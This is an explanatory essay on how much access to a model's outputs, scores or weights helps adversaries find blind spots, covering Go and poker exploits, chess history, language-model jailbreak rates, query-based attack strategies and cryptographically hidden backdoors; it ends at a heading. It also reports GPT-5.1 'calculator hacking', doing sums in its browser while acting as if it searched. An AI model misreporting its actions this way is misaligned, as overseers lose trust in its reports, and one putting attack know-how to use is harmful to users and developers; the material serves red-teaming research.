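# How much prior access to a model's outputs helps adversaries find its blind spots

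## What a blind spot is and what an adversary can see

An AI system can be far better than people at a task and still fail badly in particular situations. Researchers have found such failures in image classifiers, simulated robots, Go engines and language models, and they can stay hidden until someone looks for them. The adversary who looks may be a criminal, a rival player or a tester employed by the developer. It starts with what it has already seen of the target, the system whose failures it wants to find. It may have a collection of old games or chats, an account on a website, or the complete program. The evidence on how much each of these helps comes from chess, Go, poker and attacks on language models.

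Extensive access to a model doesn't guarantee finding its blind spots. Developers have full access to their own models, yet according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) regularly misses failures before release.

### Blind spots, weakness and noise

A blind spot is a class of situations in which a generally capable system fails reliably and can be led to fail. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define a blind spot for image classifiers as a set of pictures that a person could describe in words and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. Without the requirement that a person could describe the set, any collection of errors would qualify. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of pictures that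 show zebras with people. Its accuracy on the other 10% is zero, but it will still label the next picture of a zebra with a person correctly about nine times in ten. Errors indicate a blind spot only once someone has worked out what they share and new cases of the same sort also fail.

Random slips can mislead an observer in a similar way. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) simulated an observer that inferred an agent's blind spots from its actions. When 30% of the agent's actions were random and the observer's model did not account for randomness, the observer inferred blind spots that the agent did not have.

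Real blind spots cluster because they have causes. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a driving program trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the program drives on confidently because it represents the road the same way with or without one. They also point out that one unacceptable action is enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can rule one out, since the program may still go wrong in another real situation that it represents the same way. This matters to anyone working from records of the program's actions.

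A blind spot also has to be distinguished from general weakness, since a bad chess program fails reliably too. The clearest way to rule out weakness is to find a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which could not happen if overall strength alone decided who won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, running at superhuman settings. KataGo would easily beat any amateur, yet one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary. Over some 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It is a poor Go player that exploits a flaw particular to KataGo.

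It is also not enough for an opponent to behave strangely. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set simulated humanoid robots against each other in simple sports. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, while a trained adversary that also never stood up won 86%. In a penalty shoot-out, by contrast, random and motionless opponents won as much as 30 to 50% of games against some targets, which looks more like general weakness in those targets than a blind spot.

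### Exploitability

Game theorists have a measure of how badly a strategy can fail. Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy, beyond what perfect play would concede. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

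Here π is the fixed strategy, b(π) is the opponent's best response to it, v is the average result for the player using π, and v* is the result that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is zero. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses a quarter of a point per round, on average, to the same opponent.

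Nobody can compute this number for large games. Go has roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions, and finding the exact best response means going through all of them. If an adversary wins, the target is at least as exploitable as that result shows. Results against ordinary opponents can fall well short of the true figure. Timbers and colleagues matched a poorly trained program for Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, with a near-perfect one, which won 0.72 per game. An opponent trained specifically to exploit the weak program won about three times as much, averaged over the two seats.

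Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard the best response is to find, which matters most to a real adversary. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to the best response. They suggest measuring the difficulty of finding that response by how much training an opponent needs. Access to a model's outputs also affects this difficulty.

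### How the targets work

A game engine chooses moves by looking ahead. Older chess engines, such as Deep Blue and the 2016 version of Stockfish, search enormous numbers of continuations and score positions with a formula that people wrote and tuned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which replaced the formula with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates the final result and gives a probability for each move. The search concentrates on the lines the network rates highly, so AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. For an engine like AlphaZero, the number of visits is the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. The engine learns through self-play, in which it plays games against itself and adjusts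 the network's parameters to better predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games.

KataGo works the same way. Self-play tends to expose easy exploits, which training then corrects, but positions that rarely arise in self-play get little correction. If the network evaluates a whole class of these positions wrongly, the search starts from a wrong estimate each time it reaches one and may need far more visits to correct it.

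A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, and only later to refuse requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the basic method in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model picks up verbal cues that go with refusing, and some of those cues are harmless, so it also refuses innocent questions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's version in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. It starts with supervised training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning based on scores of the model's own answers. They found that the resulting boundary between answering and refusing was brittle. OpenAI's o3 refused a plainly worded request about setting off pyrotechnics but answered a request for the same information phrased as a neutral technical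 calculation. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so that less depends on guessing the user's intent.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse. A blind spot is a way of phrasing things that works as a jailbreak across many requests, whereas a jailbreak that works once is just an error. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three small open models. No method kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also leaving general ability intact and keeping refusal easy to correct.

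### What each level of access adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes ranking the strength of access by how close it brings its holder to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, setting resources aside. This is an adequate starting point.

An adversary with no access still knows what kind of system it faces. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who must get past a detector on the victim's machine but can't test against it first. Such an adversary can use general tricks, or prepare an attack on a substitute model that it can use freely and hope the attack also works on the real target.

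Ordinary records are saved games, chats or other outputs from normal use, which the adversary did not choose. With them, the adversary can study this particular target instead of its general type. It can look for patterns in the target's errors or train a copy to imitate its outputs (distillation). But it cannot test the target in situations missing from the records, and blind spots tend to involve situations that are rare in ordinary use.

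Attack records are saved examples of someone exploiting the target. An adversary who has them knows that a blind spot exists and has an example to copy and vary. One of the KataGo researchers, a strong Go player, learned to beat Go engines like KataGo by hand from the adversarial program's game records.

An adversary with live queries can choose each input based on earlier answers, so it can test a guess instead of waiting for the right case to appear. This is called black-box access if the adversary sees only the final output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Fees, rate limits and the risk of arousing suspicion restrict how many queries an adversary can send.

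Internal scores, such as a classifier's confidence or an engine's move probabilities, show how narrowly an attempt failed. By comparing scores across attempts, an adversary can tell whether the last change to the input helped and estimate how to change the input next. The adversary can't tell this from a bare refusal or a correct label.

An adversary with a runnable copy of the model can query it without limits or monitoring. The copy does not change, and the adversary can replay any situation as often as it likes. Gleave and colleagues explain that freezing the opponent's strategy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, in which the target is part of the environment and standard reinforcement learning applies. The adversary can also consult the copy while planning its own moves, as the KataGo attack did. That attack had gray-box access, meaning it could run the network on any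 input and see internal scores, but not the weights.

An adversary who has the network's weights, its learned parameters, has white-box access. They can compute exact gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the output. They can also inspect or alter the network's internal activity, or retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists these techniques as unavailable to anyone who can only send queries and read answers, with or without probabilities.

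The levels of access are not strictly nested. Open weights also allow unlimited private queries, so a successful attack on an open model may not depend on gradients. Attack records can be more useful than live queries, because a single record may show a blind spot that a thousand queries miss. A copy of the model can run inside sealed hardware that allows unlimited queries but keeps the weights secret. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Zhe and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary that cannot query the target but has the full weights of the public model from which a company built it.

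Suya and colleagues therefore describe access along four separate axes: whether the adversary can query the model, how detailed the replies are, and the quality and quantity of the data the adversary starts with. An attack they adapted to use the target's top few confidence scores did better than earlier attacks of that kind but, oddly, worse than the best attacks that use only the final label. An adversary can always ignore the scores, so the extra information cannot make the best possible attack worse. The result reflects how much work has gone into each setting, and the same caution applies to any comparison between levels of access based on the attacks invented so far.

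The terms for levels of access also vary in meaning. NIST's use of "gray-box" can include an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a business that holds the logs and prompts of a model it rents. Two "gray-box" success rates may therefore involve quite different kinds of access.

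### The question and three confounders

The question is how the chance of finding a blind spot, or the effort needed to find one, changes with access when the adversary's skill, computing power and target are held fixed. The ideal experiment would give equally able teams the same budget and the same frozen system, and vary only what each team could see. In real comparisons, other things usually vary too, three in particular.

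One factor is the target's strength, which depends on the attack. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack that tries many variations and follows up the promising ones broke Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% of the prompts each model answered. For a single persuasive message, the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Persuasion worked more than ten times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor, Fable 5, so a newer target is not always harder to break.

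The adversary's effort also matters. Researchers often compare attacks at an equal number of optimisation steps, but Suya and colleagues found that with equal running time some attacks fit in more steps and succeed more often. They also overturned one paper's claim to have beaten an older method by giving the older method the same access as the new one. Official testers have little time too, so a tester with four days of deep access may find less than an outsider who spends a year with only a chat window. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension from access to the model and information about it, and notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

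The target may also change between the study and the attack. Retraining can change how a model responds, but so can a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against models in their default setting, then reused them unaltered after changing only the system prompt. The new prompts gave the model a personality and had nothing to do with safety. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

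## What ordinary records reveal

Ordinary records contain the situations that users create. Chess players repeat the openings they know, and people ask chatbots for recipes and help with code, so a large collection includes thousands of examples of each. Blind spots often involve situations that these records rarely include, partly because developers notice and correct frequent failures. For instance, the large rings of stones that lead KataGo to lose seldom form in normal games of Go.

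### How many records it takes

Suppose that each record has the same small probability p of containing a particular failure, independently of the others. The chance that N records contain no example of it is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For a 95% chance of at least one example, this has to fall to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p, an adversary needs about 3/p records. This approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the failure occurs in one record in 100,000, the adversary needs about 300,000 records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that, in a sample of 100,000 chatbot replies, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance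 of appearing at least once.

Suppose that all these failures fall within one class of situations, which makes up one record in 2,000, and that the target fails in one in 50 of those cases. An adversary who can steer the target into the class needs only about 150 queries. The 300,000 records contain about the same number of cases from the class, but the adversary with queries doesn't have to go through the other records to find them. It does have to know which class to try, but even testing a hundred candidates at 150 queries each takes 15,000 queries, a twentieth of the number of records.

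Real collections of records are less informative than the formula suggests, because the records are not independent. For example, a chess program that always gives the same reply to the same moves will repeat a whole game whenever its opponent repeats their moves, and a thousand copies of that game contain no more information about the program than one copy.

If N independent records contain no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 3/N. That bound does not apply to an adversary who picks the situations. Even in ordinary use, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of testing new models on past conversations and reports that it can detect failures only if they occur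 at least once in about 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests.

### Recognising and repeating a failure

A collection can contain a failure that nobody notices, so *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the full paper on OpenAI's method, treats sample size and auditing as separate problems. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and use another model to look for misbehaviour in the results. One behaviour they looked for was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The answer may well be right, so a reader who sees only the answer has little reason to suspect anything. The automated audit would have caught this before release, but the researchers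 established that only after release, and for a single fairly common behaviour.

Recognizing misalignment depends partly on access to the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which developers can read and outsiders generally can't. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grading model, it made errors about three times as large when estimating how often models conceal their uncertainty. Averaged across all kinds of misalignment, the loss of accuracy was small.

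The adversary must also be able to reproduce the failure. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it harmfully the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

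Such counts are sensitive to mistakes by the model that judges the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge's real error rate is probably much lower, because the same procedure flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

A saved chat that contains a harmful answer may record something the model says only once in 5,000 tries. To find out how likely the answer is, the adversary has to resend the request many times, which takes live queries. The adversary also has to learn which details of the request matter, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

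### Random examples and chosen queries

Learning theorists have compared observing examples with asking questions in a simpler setting, where a learner tries to identify an unknown rule. For some rules, a learner that chooses its own questions needs only a few, while one that only sees random examples needs exponentially many.

Suppose thirty features can each be present or absent in a situation, and the target fails whenever a particular twenty of them are all present. In ordinary use, each feature is independently present half the time. The failure occurs with probability 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million, so an adversary needs about 3 million records to have a good chance of seeing it. The adversary learns little from the successes in those records, because each shows only that at least one of the twenty features was missing.

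An adversary that can query the target can start with all thirty features present, which makes the target fail. The adversary then removes one feature and tries again. If the target still fails, the feature is irrelevant and stays out; otherwise, the adversary puts it back. After testing all thirty features, the adversary knows exactly which twenty matter. Each extra required feature would double the number of records needed, but the number of queries would stay about the same.

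*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyses an algorithm that uses this stripping procedure to learn rules with several alternative causes. For a rule with m causes and n features, the algorithm needs at most mn queries about particular cases, and at most m + 1 queries in which the learner proposes a complete rule and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. A real adversary has nobody to ask for counterexamples. Angluin proved that without them, some rules with 2n features and n + 1 causes take at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 queries in the worst case.

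Chosen queries are powerful when the adversary already has a failure to work from. In the example above, the adversary found one without searching, by switching on every feature. If the target failed only at one exact combination of thirty present and absent features, each unsuccessful query would rule out only one combination, and the adversary might need more than a billion queries.

Random examples are much better suited to predicting further examples from the same source than to finding a blind spot. For the combination lock, Angluin shows that a learner can reach a rule whose predictions are almost always right, using a number of examples that grows only in proportion to n. If the learner never sees the failing combination, it can guess one that has not come up, and its predictions will rarely be wrong. Similarly, a model trained to imitate a target from ordinary records can match the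 target on nearly all ordinary inputs without sharing its blind spot.

### Flaws that no feasible number of queries will find

Chosen queries may not help at all if someone has hidden a flaw on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company builds in a hidden backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

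The construction relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a key prove that a message is theirs. If the input contains a valid signature, the altered program gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Cryptographers believe that nobody can forge such signatures in a practical amount of time. If they are right, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the two programs differ, however they choose their queries.

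The proof assumes a malicious trainer and an investigator with limited computing power, since one with unlimited power could try every possible signature. The construction works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can see the model's outputs and not its program. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for two simple training methods that build on randomly chosen features, even the weights and training data would not reveal a backdoor. Those proofs rest on other unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and they don't cover the usual ways of training large neural networks.

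With the signature method, attack records also have limited value. Someone who can request backdoored versions of any inputs they choose still can't produce a new backdoored input themselves, although a single example would reveal that something is wrong. The result rules out any general guarantee that enough testing will find every flaw. It is weaker evidence about accidental blind spots, which nobody designed to resist a search.

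### Poker strategies from observed hands

Poker provides the best measurements of how much records help, because researchers can vary the number of recorded hands and compute how much a strategy built from them wins. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, did this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. Their target was a program that played close to perfectly but too aggressively. They used a simplified version of the game that groups similar hands together, in which the best possible opponent wins 28 thousandths of a bet per game from the target. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths, and a strong player can hope to win about 50 thousandths from an opponent.

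The researchers used between 100 and 1 million recorded hands, with both players' cards visible, which is more than a player at the table would normally see. They built a model of the target by counting its actions. If the target had raised six times out of ten in some situation, the model raised there 60% of the time. Where the records had no examples, the model always called, matching the other player's bet.

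The obvious next step is to compute a best response to the model, but with few hands this can backfire. Take an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A player who knows this chooses paper every time and wins 0.1 points per round on average. A player who has watched a single round chooses whatever beats the move they saw:

| Move seen | Probability | Response | Average result per round |
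| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 40% | Paper | +0.1 |
| Paper | 30% | Scissors | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | Rock | 0 |

The average gain is 0.01 points, a tenth of what full knowledge would bring. The player now also makes the same move in every round, so an opponent who notices can win them all.

Poker adds a further problem, because a small sample leaves out most of the situations that can arise. In the missing situations, the best response is based on assuming that the target always calls, so it misses bluffs that would have made the target fold.

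An earlier method from the same research group, the restricted Nash response, tries to limit the damage by setting a single level of trust in the model. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with a certain probability and can otherwise play as well as possible. With zero trust, the method produces a safe strategy that ignores the records, and with full trust it produces the best response to the model. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising the trust made the strategy win less from the real target and easier to exploit, so ignoring the records would have been better.

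Johanson and Bowling solved this by setting the trust separately for each situation. In one version of their method, the trust c in situation I is:

$$c(I) = c_{\max} \times \min\left(\frac{n_I}{10},\, 1\right)$$

Here n<sub>I</sub> is the number of times the records show the target acting in that situation, and c<sub>max</sub> is the maximum trust, which the user sets. A situation that appears three times gets 30% of that maximum. If a situation never appears, it gets no trust, and the method prepares for the strongest possible opponent there.

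This strategy performed well at every sample size, although 100 or even 1,000 hands added very little to its winnings. As long as the ceiling was below full trust, small samples made it only slightly more exploitable. The researchers also tried trusting the model as much as the ceiling allowed in any situation that appeared at least once. Even with a million hands, that version did well against the model but worse against the real target. Unseen situations and action frequencies based on only a few examples were therefore both part of the problem.

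The source of the records also mattered. A million hands of the target playing against itself were "of no use" to the earlier method, which did much better with a million hands against a program called Probe. Probe never folds, and it calls or raises at random, which leads the target into every situation its own strategy allows. The target, the method and the number of hands were the same, so this is close to a controlled test of ordinary records against records from an opponent that steers the game. Steering helped even though Probe has no skill and doesn't adapt. The newer method could use the self-play records, but it also did better with Probe's.

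Luck affects poker results so much that someone judging an exploit by its winnings alone can need more than a million games to detect a difference of 0.01 bets per game. The target also has to stay the same throughout those games, as it did in this study. The poker program Libratus, by contrast, revised its strategy overnight during its match against professionals.

### Poker strategies with full access

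An opponent that can consult the target's full strategy can win far more than ordinary results suggest. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examined programs from an annual computer competition in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips. In matches between the top three programs of 2016, the winning margin was always below 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced opening bets.

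The local best response attack tracks the probability that the target holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Whenever the target acts, the attack looks up how often the target would have acted that way with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody will bet again. This strategy is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but it requires the exact probabilities of the target's actions with cards it does not hold, which no collection of games contains.

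The attack won more than 3,180 per hand from each of the four competition programs tested, including those that came second and third in 2016. A program that always folds loses 750 per hand, less than a quarter as much. Even when the attack could only fold or call, it won between 407 and 1,048 per hand. Much of the weakness came from the programs treating similar hands as identical to save computation.

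Ordinary match results were also a poor predictor of which program was most vulnerable. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but the attack won less from Act1 than from any other program.

The large winnings depended on the attack's design as well as its access. Against one program, the attack won 619 per hand when it could bet from the first round, and 5,062 when the researchers made it wait until the third round to bet. Against a fifth program, which did not group hands together, it lost 536 per hand with a few bet sizes and won 2,403 with 56 bet sizes. An attack that fails despite full access may therefore be poorly designed.

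The amounts in the two poker studies are not comparable, because the games, targets and units differ. Access also doesn't fully explain the gap between 24 and 3,180, because the rival programs were designed to play well in general, while the attack was built to exploit its specific opponent. But the 3,180 is a lower bound on what an attack could win, since a better attack would win more.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

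A sample without failures can still be informative if it includes a measure of how close the target came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given query produces a harmful output as this measure. A model may refuse two requests when each is asked once, even though it would give a harmful answer to one of them once in a thousand attempts and to the other once in a billion. The highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger.

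To use this regularity, the researchers convert each probability q into a score, ψ. They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q), \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the riskiest of n future queries, they set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

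In one test, researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

An adversary who has only saved chats can't use this method, because a chat shows one answer and the forecast requires the probability of that answer. The researchers mostly computed these probabilities from the model's internal scores. In a smaller test that used only outputs, they had to draw 100 to 500 answers to each query.

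The forecast also gives the size of the worst failure without showing which input causes it, but it can still help an adversary decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked correctly 79% of the time.

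The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample and that adversaries don't adapt to what they see. The first assumption can fail even without an adversary. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that this can happen when a rare kind of input is missing from the sample, because the line then describes only the common kinds. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. Jones and colleagues got better results, possibly because they had another model write all the queries about a substance from similar instructions, which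 probably made the queries more alike than those of real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that the model's risk on rare inputs continues the pattern seen on common ones. In two artificial test settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. It requires the ability to retrain the target model, so it helps developers more than adversaries.

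Williams and colleagues forecast how often failures will occur by counting them in replies to past conversations. Across several GPT-5 models, their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and much less to changes in what users asked.

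Outsiders can try the same thing with other people's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll combined ordinary inputs with live queries by having five newer models write fresh replies to chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The estimated failure rates were typically within about a factor of three of those in private data, but errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with tools and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Old chats are therefore a reasonable guide to common conversational failures but a poor guide to failures in new kinds of use.

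Investigators with access to a model's weights can measure some rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 answers, they can estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, an investigator would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure. But the method measures the risk of a request the investigator already has, and finding an unknown class of dangerous requests still requires a search over inputs.

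## Knowing the type of program and knowing the program itself: human–computer chess

Chess programs of the same type share some faults. For decades, most strong programs chose their moves in much the same way and went wrong in the same sorts of position, so a player who had never seen a particular program could still guess which positions to steer it into. Other faults are specific to one program, such as a bad move in its opening book (the moves it plays from memory at the start of a game). A player needs the program's games or, better, a copy of the program to find these.

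Between 1978 and 2006, strong players faced the best programs in a series of public matches, with widely varying access to the programs beforehand. In 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to a machine he had hardly seen. In 2002, his successor Vladimir Kramnik drew with a program he had been able to study for months. The contrast suggests that access helped a lot, but the machines, the players and the quality of their play also differed from match to match.

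### The search horizon

A traditional chess program looks ahead a certain number of ply, where a ply is one move by one player, before it applies its scoring formula. Events beyond that point, called the search horizon, affect its choice only if the formula happens to account for them. In *Man Versus Machine*, a history of human–computer chess, Müller and Schaeffer (2018) point out that a program searching eight ply deep will not make a blunder that shows up within four moves by each side. If the consequences take fifteen ply to appear, the same program treats each step towards them as harmless.

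Faster computers pushed the horizon back only slowly. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Programs skip lines that cannot change their decision, which at best cuts the number that matter at each ply to about the square root of 35, or 6. The number of positions N needed to search d ply deep is then roughly:

$$N \approx 6^d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx \frac{\ln N}{\ln 6}$$

If each extra ply takes six times as much computation, a computer 100 times as fast can search about 2.6 ply deeper in the same time (ln 100 / ln 6). This is a rough estimate, because real programs follow some lines much further than others, but it explains how people could still plan beyond the search depth of machines that got much faster every few years.

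Closed positions made this easiest. In an open position, captures and checks come quickly, and the search finds them. In a closed one, the pawns block each other, and both sides may spend ten or more moves regrouping behind them before anyone breaks through. Nearly all of a program's moves then score about the same within its search horizon, so it chooses between them on tiny differences and may weaken its position for no reason.

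The formulas also handled lasting features of a position badly. In a 1993 game against David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title, the program Hitech captured a pawn with a rook that could never get out again. The sides had equal material, but the trapped rook was useless, and Hitech lost. Programs also rarely rated a good position as worth more than a pawn, so they took pawns they should have left alone.

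### David Levy and "do nothing"

David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), built a method on these faults. He summed it up as "do nothing but do it very well". In *Computer slayer*, Keene (1989) quotes the British AI researcher Donald Michie on how it worked. Levy aimed for blocked positions with no tactics and waited. Sooner or later the program drifted into a strategically lost position, and its calculations did not show this. Michie added that a stronger player who knew less about computers might lose patience, try tactics and go wrong in the complications.

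Levy beat Chess 4.7 in 1978 and Cray Blitz in 1984, and his method was easy to teach. Michie reports that Levy spent about an hour briefing Dominic Lawson, a former county player well below grandmaster strength, before Lawson played a 30-minute game against Deep Thought. The program had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen about a month earlier. Deep Thought's own moves put it in serious trouble, but Lawson ran short of time and lost. To get that far, he had needed only an account of how such programs go wrong, not special access to Deep Thought.

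In December 1989 Levy played Deep Thought and lost all four games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, he had prepared with the chess master Danny Kopec, but he had not competed seriously for more than ten years and made too many blunders. One game lasted only 22 moves, which left little time for slow play to work. Deep Thought's operator later told Levy that the team had added 30 new terms to its scoring formula before the match.

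Deep Thought still had the weakness Levy knew about in 1989, but he no longer played well enough to exploit it. In 1991 the Australian master Darryl Johansen, who knew that programs of the time handled closed positions badly, blocked the centre against Deep Thought on his seventh move. The program shuffled its pieces for most of the next fifteen moves while Johansen built up an attack on the other side of the board, and he won easily.

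### How far general knowledge went

The Harvard Cup, an American event in which grandmasters played programs with 25 minutes a side, gave the grandmasters a regular chance to use such knowledge. They took 84% of the points in 1989 and still took 65% in 1995, the last year it was held. Joel Benjamin, the most successful of them, had won 14 games and drawn five without a loss before 1995, when he lost in the first round to Chessmaster 4000, a program sold to the public. At Aegon, a larger Dutch tournament, the programs first outscored the humans in 1993, but Müller and Schaeffer caution that the line-ups changed too much from year to year for the results to be compared.

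General knowledge was less reliable in a single game. Players were often advised to choose an unusual opening move, so that the program had to leave its opening book and calculate its own moves. Alexander Shabalov tried this against WChess in 1994 and lost. Players were also advised to head for an endgame, where programs were supposed to be weak. Susan Polgar did so against MChess Pro in 1995 and lost. Bronstein, who scored 11½ out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 Aegon tournaments, agreed that closed positions were the usual recipe but took a different approach: he gave up a pawn, let the program chase more material, and attacked its king. His method looked little like Levy's on the board, though both exploited formulas that overrated what could be counted. Someone who knew only the typical faults would have had to guess which approach suited a given program.

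Knowing the individual program could help a player prepare more specifically, but often little information about it was available. When the former world champion Anatoly Karpov played Deep Thought in 1990, the program chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which it had played only three times before, in games that had not circulated widely. The day before the game, an expert told Karpov to expect this opening. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, thought Karpov was less well prepared than Kasparov had been for his two games against Deep Thought in 1989, perhaps for this reason. Karpov still won, after both sides made mistakes in the endgame.

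A weakness in one program may also last for only one game. In 1993 Larsen played a four-game match against a prototype of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that succeeded Deep Thought. He won the first game by exchanging the machine's knights and keeping the position closed, which left its bishops ineffective. The programmers traced the problem partly to a limit they had placed on the search and partly to the machine's failure to open lines for its bishops. After they adjusted the program, it drew the other three games without difficulty.

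### Kasparov against Deep Blue

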